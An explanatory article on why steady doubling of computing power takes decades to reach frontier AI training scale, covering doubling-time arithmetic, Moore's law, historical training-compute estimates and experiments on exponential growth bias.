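# Why steady doubling of computing power takes decades to reach frontier AI scale

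## How long a steady doubling takes to reach a given multiple

An AI model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer repeatedly adjusts until the model performs its task well. This process, called training, consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the final training run. Researchers track it because models with more training compute have generally performed better, and because they can estimate it for both 1950s learning programs and 2020s chatbots.

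The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for more than half a century, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023). The pattern is named after Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who described it in 1965. Until about 2010, training compute grew at a similar rate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a trend to 19 milestone systems from 1952 to 2010. The trend rises almost seven billion times, from 3 × 10⁴ operations (30,000, about eight hours' work for a person who does one sum a second) to 2 × 10¹⁴ (200 trillion).

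The end point is still tiny by present standards. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for its H100, a widely used AI chip, in a 16-bit number format common in training. That speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, and is halved without it, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. At the lower speed, one chip would perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in a fifth of a second. Large training runs usually achieve only 30 to 50% of peak, so half a second is more realistic. In the more precise 32-bit format, at 67 trillion operations a second, the same work would take about three seconds. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip, with a preliminary specification of 4,000 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format, would take a twentieth of a second at that speed.

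So 58 years of exponential growth led to an amount of arithmetic that a single chip can now do almost instantly. A short formula explains how both facts can be true.

### What the units count

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. Notation varies: NVIDIA writes "teraFLOPS" for a speed (trillions of operations per second), while Sevilla and colleagues write "FLOPs" for an amount. Some authors use a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the amount of computation a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.

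Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large database of AI models, uses two main methods. One is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this to ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 30% utilization, the total comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

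The other method estimates training compute from the model's design. Running one example through a network takes about two FLOP per connection, one to multiply and one to add. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, for a total of about six FLOP per connection per example. For the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process one token (a word or piece of a word). Tripling that to include the adjustment step and multiplying by 25,000 tokens a batch and 300,000 batches gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

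For comparisons across decades, it matters that Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of floating-point operations for old systems that worked with whole numbers. It also ignores precision, so a 16-bit multiplication counts as much as a more precise 32-bit one. The half-second comparison above depends on ignoring precision, but the three-second one does not.

### The waiting-time formula

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. It follows that the quantity always needs the same time to double, whatever its size. The physicist Al Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, writes such growth as a starting value multiplied by a power of two. For training compute, with C₀ as the present level and T as the doubling time, the level after a time t is

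C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings that fit into the time t. To find the wait for a target, set C(t) equal to the target, divide both sides by C₀ and take the logarithm to base 2, which counts how many doublings make up a given multiple. The result is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

The 1952–2010 trend provides a check on this calculation. Compute grew by a factor of 6.7 billion, which is 32.6 doublings. At the 21.3-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues estimate, that growth would take 57.9 years, which matches the length of the period.

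The same formula shows why frontier scale was so far off. A frontier model is one of the few largest by training compute at its release. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 10¹¹ times the level at which the old trend ended, or 36.5 more doublings. At 21.3 months each, those doublings take 65 years, so a field that had stayed on its pre-2010 trend would have reached GPT-4's scale in about 2075. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a typical system of 2010 against a record-holder of 2023. Starting from a level 100 times higher would bring the date forward by 12 years, to 2063.

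### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Authors quote the same growth rate in three different ways. Besides the doubling time there is the growth factor, the number by which the quantity multiplies each year, and there is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.32 doublings. With the doubling time T in months, the conversions are

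growth factor per year = 2^(12/T)

T = 12 × log 2 ÷ log(growth factor)

OOM per year = log₁₀(growth factor) = 3.61 ÷ T

A growth factor of 5 therefore means a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports this pace for frontier language models since 2020. A doubling time of 21.3 months means a growth factor of 1.48. The table compares these rates with Moore's law and two other rates from Epoch AI's page.

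| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.41 | 24 months | 0.15 |
| Training compute, 1952–2010 | 1.48 | 21.3 months | 0.17 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 20.9 months | 0.17 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

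Bartlett gives a familiar shortcut for estimating the doubling time in years, which is to divide 70 by the percentage growth per year. It works well for growth of a few per cent but fails badly for fast growth. A fivefold yearly increase is growth of 400%, and 70 ÷ 400 gives a doubling time of about two months, but the true figure is more than five months.

Rounding also distorts the result, because any error in the rate compounds. Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 21.3 months in their results, "roughly every 20 months" in their abstract and 18 months in their conclusion. (The last figure may come from rounding 0.17 OOM a year to 0.2, which converts back to 18 months.) Over 58 years, a 21.3-month doubling multiplies compute by about 7 billion, a 20-month doubling by 30 billion and an 18-month doubling by more than 400 billion.

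### Waits for multiples from a thousand to a trillion

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (9.97), and each further factor of a thousand takes about ten more, so a millionfold increase takes about twenty. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the waits below, in years.

| Multiple of the present level | Doublings | Doubling every 24 months | Every 21.3 months | Every 5.2 months |
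|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ (a thousand) | 10.0 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 4.3 |
| 10⁶ (a million) | 19.9 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 8.6 |
| 10⁹ (a billion) | 29.9 | 59.8 | 53.1 | 13.0 |
| 10¹² (a trillion) | 39.9 | 79.7 | 70.8 | 17.3 |

Under Moore's law, with one doubling every two years, a millionfold gain in computing power takes about 40 years. At the recent growth rate of frontier training compute, it takes less than nine. A trillionfold gain at that rate takes less than 18 years, which is shorter than the roughly 20 years Moore's law needs for a thousandfold gain.

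The formula roughly predicts the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-3 in late May 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 took 67 times as much, or about six doublings. At 5.2 months per doubling, that increase would take a little under 32 months. The two releases were about 34 months apart.

### Errors in the doubling time and errors in the target

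Calculating a date from the formula requires a doubling time and a target, and both can only be estimated. An error in the doubling time affects the date very differently from an error in the target.

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so overestimating the doubling time by 10% adds about five months to a four-year wait and four years to a forty-year wait. The uncertainty in the historical rate is much larger than 10%. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 17 to 29 months for the years before 2010, which puts the wait for a millionfold gain between 28 and 48 years.

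The target affects the forecast date only through its logarithm, so underestimating it by a given factor delays the date by the number of doublings in that factor, however distant the target was. A tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings. A thousandfold error adds ten, which take 20 years at a two-year doubling time and a little over 4 years at 5.2 months. A forecaster on the old trend would have to misjudge the target by a factor of almost 3,000 to move the date as much as the 17-to-29-month range of doubling times does.

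Bartlett made the same point about oil and other finite resources. If consumption grows exponentially, one can reliably estimate how long a resource will last without knowing accurately how much of it there is, because even a much larger stock would last only a few doubling times longer.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) applied the arithmetic to the processing speed of the human brain. The formula works for speeds as well as amounts, since it applies to anything that doubles steadily. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and used two estimates of the brain's speed: 10¹⁴, from scaling up a calculation about the retina, and 10¹⁷, from counting synapses and how often they carry signals. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he estimated that supercomputers would reach the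 lower speed between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

A thousandfold disagreement about the brain shifted the answer by only 11 to 16 years. The bare formula gives 10 to 15 years and puts the last of the four dates at the end of 2021, so Bostrom seems to have rounded generously. Bostrom wrote that a further tenfold increase in the higher target would add "three to five years", which is about how long 3.3 doublings take at 12 and at 18 months each. For the higher target, choosing between those two doubling times changed the date by nine years, nearly as much as the factor of 1,000 did.

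An error in the starting level affects a forecast in the same way as an error in the target, because only the ratio of the two matters. The poor quality of some compute estimates therefore need not make a forecast useless. Epoch AI has 90% confidence that its estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3 for the best-documented models, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative, which include GPT-4. The same error shifts the forecast date much further when growth is slow. Errors of those sizes shift it by 8, 17 and 26 months at a 5.2-month doubling time, and by about 3, 6 and 9 years at a 21.3-month doubling time.

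An error in the target multiple has little effect on the estimated time only if computing power keeps doubling at the assumed rate. A higher target takes longer to reach, which leaves more time for the rate to change. If it does, the doublings still add up, but each period needs its own doubling time.

### Why growth factors multiply

The doubling time of training compute is itself the result of other trends. The simplest way to split it up is

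compute per run = money spent × operations per dollar

When one quantity is multiplied by another, their growth factors also multiply. If a developer triples its spending each year and each dollar buys twice as many operations as the year before, its compute grows sixfold a year. Growth rates add when they are measured in orders of magnitude or doublings per year. Doubling times neither multiply nor add. For example, two trends that each double every 12 months combine into one that doubles every 6 months.

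Epoch AI's current figures fit the rule. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold yearly growth in training compute. One shouldn't read too much into the match, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and chips' performance per dollar has improved in spurts.

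Rising budgets multiply training compute by 3.5 a year, or 1.8 doublings, and better chips multiply it by 1.49, or 0.6 doublings, so on these figures budgets account for about three quarters of the growth. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and less of it to better hardware. If budgets stayed flat and only chips improved, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.49 a year, almost exactly the rate from 1952 to 2010, and the next thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of four.

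## Why early doublings add so little, and how people misjudge them

Any ten doublings multiply training compute by about a thousand, but later doublings add far more operations. On the 1952–2010 trend, the first ten doublings raised training compute from 30,000 operations to about 30 million, and the last ten raised it from about 200 billion to 200 trillion. Each set of ten took a little under 18 years, but the last ten added more than six million times as many operations as the first ten.

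### Absolute and proportional gain

When a quantity doubles, it gains an amount equal to the level it had already reached. A short sum makes the consequence exact. Take a series that starts at 1 and doubles n times, and call its total S:

S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n

2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2^n + 2^(n+1)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels every term except 2^(n+1) and 1, which leaves

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1

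In the series 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^n, the next number is 2^(n+1), which is one more than all the earlier numbers combined. So if every record-setting AI model used twice the training compute of the previous record-holder, each new one would use more than all the earlier record-holders combined.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) retells the best-known illustration of repeated doubling. The inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains in total. The 33rd square alone holds one grain more than that, and the whole board holds about 18 billion billion.

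The last k doublings add 1 − 2^(−k) of the final level, so the last three add seven eighths of it and the last seven add more than 99%. At the pre-2010 doubling time of 21.3 months, seven doublings take about 12 and a half years, so more than 99% of the absolute growth between 1952 and 2010 came after the middle of 1997. At the recent doubling time of 5.2 months, seven doublings take three years.

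However, each doubling takes the same amount of time, so going from one unit to two brings a target as much closer in time as going from half the target to all of it. Progress is steady when measured in doublings, but someone who looks at the absolute amount of computing power will see almost none until the last few doublings.

### Filling Lake Michigan

The journalist Kevin Drum applied this to computers in a 2013 article on robots and jobs for the American magazine Mother Jones. He imagined Lake Michigan empty in 1940, then refilled by starting with one fluid ounce (about 30 millilitres) and doubling the amount every 18 months. In *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), a post about the article, Drum presented the lake as his version of the "back half of the chessboard", an analogy he credited to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

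Lake Michigan holds about 4,900 cubic kilometres of water, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces. Reaching that volume from a single ounce takes 57.2 doublings, or 85.8 years at 18 months each, so the lake fills in late 2025. The table shows the progress, with depths that assume the water is spread evenly over the lake bed.

| Start of year | Water in the lake | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3 litres | less than a millionth of a millimetre |
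| 1970 | 31,000 litres | less than a millionth of a millimetre |
| 2000 | 0.03 cubic kilometres | 0.6 millimetres |
| 2010 | 3.3 cubic kilometres | 6 centimetres |
| 2020 | 340 cubic kilometres | 6 metres |
| Late 2025 | 4,900 cubic kilometres | 85 metres |

In 2010, after 70 of the 86 years, the water would barely cover a person's feet. The lake is still half empty in spring 2024, 18 months before the end. (The table assumes that the total doubles. If each new pour doubles instead, the lake holds about twice as much at most dates, by the sum above, and overflows in mid-2025.)

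Drum chose this lake because its volume in fluid ounces roughly matches the human brain's computing power in calculations per second. The figure is close to the higher of Bostrom's two estimates, 10¹⁷. Wood's interview with Drum, *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* (2013), takes its title from the comparison. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes Drum's description of computers going from a trillionth of the brain's power to a billionth, a millionth and then a thousandth, as their uses moved from ballistics to accounting, word processing and speech recognition. Drum argued that none of this looked like progress toward artificial intelligence because even a thousandth of a brain is not much more than a hamster has.

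The lake illustrates well how long a fixed threshold can stay out of reach, but it describes the progress along the way less well, because it makes progress toward AI proportional to computing power, as depth is to water. If each doubling instead improved a system by a similar amount, early doublings would bring as much visible progress as late ones. Drum's list of applications fits this pattern fairly well, since speech recognition is much harder than accounting, and computers could do it with a small fraction of his estimate of the brain's computing power.

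### Why an exponential curve has no knee

Drum wrote that continuous growth "can look insignificant for a long time and then suddenly explode". The curve looks that way on an ordinary graph, even though the water grows at the same rate throughout, doubling every 18 months in both 1945 and 2020.

The apparent bend, often called the knee, comes from the scale of the graph. On a linear plot, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the vertical axis usually runs from zero to the last value. If the plot ends at time E, the height of the curve at an earlier time t, as a fraction of the full height, is

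height = 2^(−(E − t)/T)

where T is again the doubling time. The height depends only on how long before the end of the plot t falls. The curve reaches 1% of the full height 6.6 doublings before the end and 10% of it 3.3 doublings before the end, whatever the end date is.

For the lake, those points come about ten years and five years before the end of the plot. On a graph that runs to late 2025, the line lies almost flat on the axis until about 2016 and then shoots up. A graph that stops in 1970 has the same shape, but the line shoots up from about 1960, when the lake held only about 300 litres. If the graph is extended to a later date, the knee moves later too.

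A logarithmic plot removes the illusion by giving every doubling the same vertical distance. Taking the logarithm of the growth formula gives

log₂ C(t) = log₂ C₀ + t/T

which is a straight line with a slope of 1/T. A bend in such a plot means that the doubling time itself has changed, and it stays at the same date however far the graph extends. The shorter doubling time of training compute after about 2010 shows up as a bend of this kind, so it is a real change in the trend.

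### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extrapolate exponential growth. In the best-known experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants a rising series of yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value five years later. The series grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, each year, so the correct answer is 22,026. Nine in ten participants gave less than half of that.

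Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), restate the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people extrapolate as if it were

y = (α e^(βb))^x

Here β is the share of the exponent a person takes into account, and α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. A perfect forecaster would have a value of 1 for both. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

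With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a participant multiplies the series by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and predicts about 400 instead of 22,026. The same error turns a doubling time of 18 months into seven and a half years, so such a person would expect a computing target to take five times as long as it does. Many participants had an α somewhat above 1, which made their answers less extreme.

More data does not seem to help people predict exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), gave 128 psychology students at Leiden the same rising curves with three, five or seven data points. Predictions from students who saw seven points were roughly a third as large as predictions from those who saw three. One explanation is that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, and more points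 make those differences smaller. If that is right, someone who looks at a trend every year may underestimate it more than someone who checks once a decade.

People judge exponential change better when the series falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students in Utrecht falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and asked for intuitive answers within 30 seconds each. One group predicted a later value. The typical student in this group took account of 54 to 65% of the exponent, and the best quarter predicted correctly. Another group named the year in which the series would fall to a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and even the weaker students in this group answered between 1980 and 1982.

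Forecasting computing power also involves estimating when a series will reach a given level. The experiment suggests that people may judge such dates better from a falling quantity, like the price of a fixed amount of computation, than from a rising one, like the number of operations a dollar buys. The improvement was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same time. One curve in each pair started slowly and sped up, while the other started fast and levelled off. In 67% of cases the students expected the curve that levelled off to get there first.

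Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the same error outside the laboratory. They call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition. For example, an investment that earns 7% a year grows 7.6-fold in 30 years, but someone who forgets that interest itself earns interest would expect only 3.1-fold growth. Stango and Zinman measured the bias from a question about loan interest in US household surveys of 1977 and 1983. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after they controlled for many other household characteristics. Because this is a correlation, it is weaker evidence about cause than the experiments are.

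The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on growth that participants cared about. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

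In another of the three studies, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of cases, said it doubled every three days, and asked for the number 15 days later. That is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Some participants first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found no such benefit when people extrapolated year by year. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more receptive because the virus was personally relevant to them. Another possible reason is that each step in the later study was exactly one doubling, which is easy to calculate.

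People also show this bias when they read graphs. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends on scatterplots. They varied the vertical scale, the amount of noise, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth in noisy data. Logarithmic graphs can make an epidemic's growth understandable, according to the University of Salzburg's *Covid 19 how to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth*, which reports on work by a team led by the psychologists Florian Hutzler and Stefan Hawelka.

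### Expecting too much too early

In these experiments, people mainly underestimated how large a growing quantity would become. People can also make the opposite mistake and expect large gains early on. Both errors can come from treating exponential growth as linear, and which one a person makes depends on what they already know.

People who extend the first few values in a straight line will underestimate later growth, and people who draw a straight line from the first value to the last will overestimate every value in between. In late 1982, halfway through Drum's schedule, Lake Michigan would hold about 12,000 cubic metres of water, enough for five Olympic swimming pools. A person who knew that the lake would be full in late 2025 might expect it to be half full at that point.

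Lammers and colleagues found something close to this pattern. Their participants overestimated the number of cases on the first three of the five days and underestimated it on the last two. But they were guessing about the recent past and had probably already heard some case numbers. None of the experiments above tested whether people overestimate the early part of a future process. A direct test would give participants the start, the end and the length of a doubling process, and ask them to predict the values in between.

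Forecasters who underestimate the later growth in a long computing trend predict too late a date for reaching a distant target. People who expect large early gains conclude that the trend has stalled when it is on schedule.

### When waiting finishes a computation sooner

Steady doubling also gives anyone with a very large computation to run a choice between starting now and waiting for a faster computer. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out which was better, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. They called waiting before buying the computer "slacking".

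Let W be the time the job would take on a computer bought today. A computer bought after a delay of t is 2^(t/T) times as fast, so the time from today until the job finishes is

F(t) = t + W × 2^(−t/T)

Waiting makes the first term longer and the second shorter. To find the best delay, take the derivative with respect to t and set it to zero:

1 − (W × ln 2 ÷ T) × 2^(−t/T) = 0

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Solving for t gives

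best delay = T × log₂(W × ln 2 ÷ T)

F curves upwards everywhere, so this point is a minimum. Waiting helps only when W is longer than T ÷ ln 2, which is 26 months at an 18-month doubling time. At the best starting time, the second term of F equals T ÷ ln 2, so a job longer than that should wait until a new computer could finish it in 26 months.

| Time the job takes on today's computer | Best delay | Running time | Total |
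|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 years | 8 months | 26 months | 34 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 26 months | 66 months |
| 100 years | 100 months | 26 months | 126 months |
| 1,000 years | 159 months | 26 months | 185 months |

Waiting saves very little time on jobs near the threshold. It saves about four and a half years on a ten-year job, and a job that would take a thousand years on today's computer can be finished in a little over 15, including the wait. Beyond the threshold, each tenfold increase in the size of the job adds five years, or 3.3 doublings, to the total time.

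The 26 months are the time in which computing speed grows by a factor of e, and they also connect the rule to the sum at the start of this section. If speed has doubled every 18 months for a very long time, a machine kept continuously up to date has done as much work in its whole history as today's computer would do in 26 months. The work done in the first decades of a huge job therefore adds almost nothing to the total.

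The physics article *Simulations* (2012) gives the same rule with a time constant of 2.17 years and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computers stop improving during the wait, the time spent waiting is wasted.

The threshold depends on which doubling time applies. For a developer with a fixed budget, the relevant doubling time is that of chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 20.9 months. The threshold is then about 30 months. If the budget also grows, so that available compute doubles every 5.2 months, the threshold falls to 7.5 months. This is one reason training runs cannot usefully last for years.

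Gottbrath and colleagues also assume that the owner buys one computer and runs the whole job on it. If the owner could keep moving the job to the newest machine at no extra cost, waiting would never help, and the ten-year job would finish in 45 months instead of 66.

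## 1952 to 2009: training compute doubles about every two years

The doubling time of 21.3 months for the decades before 2010 comes from a straight line fitted to the training compute of 19 learning systems. Individual systems can lie far above or below that line. The table lists some of the best-known systems, with Epoch AI's estimate for each next to the trend value at the same date.

| Year | System | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend at that date (FLOP) |
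|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Theseus | Finding the way through a maze | 40 | (before the trend starts) |
| 1957 | Perceptron Mark I | Telling simple images apart | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| 1959 | Samuel's checkers program | Playing checkers | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁵ |
| 1966 | IBM speaker verification | Confirming who is speaking | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁷ |
| 1975 | Cognitron | Recognising visual patterns | 5.2 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁸ |
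| 1980 | Neocognitron | Recognising patterns anywhere in an image | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 1987 | NETtalk | Pronouncing written English | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Playing backgammon | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Reading handwritten digits | 2.8 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² |
| 2003 | Neural language model (NPLM) | Predicting the next word | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹³ |
| 2009 | Deep belief networks on graphics chips | Finding features in images | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

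The mathematician Claude Shannon built Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse. It found its way out of a labyrinth and could remember the course, according to Our World in Data. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was closer to modern systems because it weighted each input and adjusted the weights whenever it answered wrongly.

The two game-playing programs lie furthest above the trend among the table's pre-2000 systems, Samuel's by a factor of almost 800 and TD-Gammon by almost 90. Both learned by playing against themselves, so they produced their own training examples and could use as much computing time as their owners allowed. A digit-reading program like LeNet-5 needs people to collect and label its training examples first, which may explain why it used only about a sixth of TD-Gammon's training compute, even though it came six years later.

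Training compute also differs enormously between systems from the same year. Epoch AI estimates 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP for a version of the perceptron published in March 1960, and 6,600 FLOP for ADALINE, a simple learning device from Stanford published three months later. No system in Epoch AI's table exceeded the perceptron's figure until NETtalk in 1987.

### The fitted line and its range

Sevilla and colleagues fitted the line to the logarithm of each system's training compute. The fit has an R² of 0.77, so the date alone accounts for 77% of the variation in the logarithms.

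They then tested how much the doubling time depends on which systems are in the sample. Using a method called bootstrapping, they redrew the sample 1,000 times, so that some systems appeared more than once and others not at all. Each time, they also multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors. In 95% of the draws, the doubling time was between 17.0 and 29.3 months.

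A ten-billionfold increase in training compute takes 33.2 doublings. That is 59 years at 21.3 months per doubling, 47 years at 17.0 months and 81 years at 29.3 months. On the old trend, training compute would reach GPT-4's level in 2075, or between 2062 and 2099 given that range of doubling times.

The central estimate of the doubling time changes little with the choice of systems. Sevilla and colleagues get 19.6 months when they add seven systems from 2010 and 2011, and 19.9 months when they use only the ten systems that set a record for training compute when they came out.

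Epoch AI's current table has training compute estimates for 62 systems up to the end of 2009, more than three times as many as the original sample. A straight line fitted to all of them gives a doubling time of about 20.5 months, or 21.4 without Theseus. The R² is about 0.7.

However, growth was much less even than a single trend line would show. The doubling time was about five years for the 14 systems from 1957 to 1986, and about 15 months for the 47 systems from 1987 to 2009. The early figure is very uncertain because the 14 points are so scattered that they fit anything from no growth to a doubling every 26 months. Splitting the data just before NETtalk also exaggerates the contrast, since NETtalk used almost 40 times as much training compute as the previous record holder. Still, the 21-month doubling time looks more like an average of a slow period and a fast one than a rate that held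 throughout.

### Possible errors in the data

Nineteen systems is a small sample for 58 years, and it is not a random one. Sevilla and colleagues looked for systems that advanced the state of the art and had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a notable setting. Epoch AI's current rules are similar, though the citation threshold is now 5,000. Many early systems are therefore in the data because they later became famous.

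Picking unusually large systems affects the doubling time only if the selection works differently in different decades. If it works the same way throughout, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. Sevilla and colleagues point out that obscure papers from recent decades are easier to find than those from the 1960s. They expect a larger sample to include more small experiments from the later years, which would make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer. The 62 systems in Epoch AI's table show no sign of this, but the same research group chose them through a similar process.

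Epoch AI's table also has no training compute figure for about half of its systems from before 2010, and the Cognitron is the only system from the 1970s with one. If the systems without figures used much more or less compute than the others from their time, the slope could change.

The existing estimates are often reconstructions. When a paper gives too little detail to count the operations, researchers rely on the training time and the computer's speed, and may have to guess one or both. In their summary of the project, Sevilla and colleagues write that they often assumed a utilization of 10% for graphics chips and guessed the chip model from the year of publication. Unlike a count of operations, such a guess is partly circular. If an analyst assumes that a researcher used a typical computer of the time, the estimates will rise with the speed of typical computers, whatever the researcher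 actually used.

Errors that vary at random from one system to the next mainly add scatter. An error that changes steadily over time distorts the doubling time more, but even a large one has a limited effect over such a long period. Suppose the estimates for 1952 were ten times too low and the error shrank steadily to zero by 2010. The true increase would then be 29.3 doublings instead of 32.6, and the doubling time would be 23.7 months.

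These figures leave out the trial runs that researchers make before the final training run, because papers rarely report them. If researchers made more trial runs per system in the 2000s than in the 1950s, the total compute used to develop a system grew faster than the trend.

### OpenAI's 2019 addendum and the AI winters

In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to an analysis of training compute it had published the year before, and found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Sevilla and colleagues report that the older systems came from ten papers. OpenAI reprogrammed the old models where it could and counted their operations. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two to three for systems after 2012.

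A two-year doubling time is well within the 17-to-29-month range. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the studies were independent, but Sevilla and colleagues followed OpenAI's methods for estimating compute, and both groups looked for famous systems.

People usually describe the history of AI funding as a series of booms and "AI winters", periods of low funding and interest, the best known in the mid-1970s and around 1990. OpenAI also compared the trend with this history and concluded that neither the booms nor the winters had much effect on the compute used for training.

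Epoch AI's larger table supports this for the second winter. Between NETtalk in June 1987 and TD-Gammon in May 1992, the highest estimate rose more than 600-fold, about ninety times as much as the 21.3-month trend would predict. The first winter is harder to judge because the table has only one estimate for the 1970s. That winter fell within the 27 years without a new record, but we can't tell whether reduced funding prolonged that stretch. It cannot have caused all of it, since the stretch began in 1960, when enthusiasm for AI was high.

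### What Moore predicted in 1965 and 1975

Training compute grew at about the rate of Moore's law, but Moore's forecasts were about the number of components on a chip, which is a narrower measure than computing power. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number that minimized the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, so beyond some point the cost per component rises. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50. Moore wrote that it had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

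The forecast was nearly right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, the ten years brought nine doublings.

Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, lowered his projected rate and split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The number of components on a chip had doubled yearly for sixteen years, growing by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's area on wiring and insulation.

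Engineers had almost used up that last source of growth. Moore expected at most another factor of four from it, and concluded that the doubling time might lengthen to two years by the end of the 1970s. His numbers would have supported a slightly faster rate, since a factor of 640 in 16 years is one doubling every 21 months. The Computer History Museum's *1965* also attributes the revision to Moore's newer data, which included more microprocessors. These packed their components less densely than memory chips did.

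### Transistors, speed and price

Neither of Moore's forecasts gave a growth rate for computing speed. People later applied his law to nearly every measure of computer performance, as *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* points out. Three of these measures are easy to confuse.

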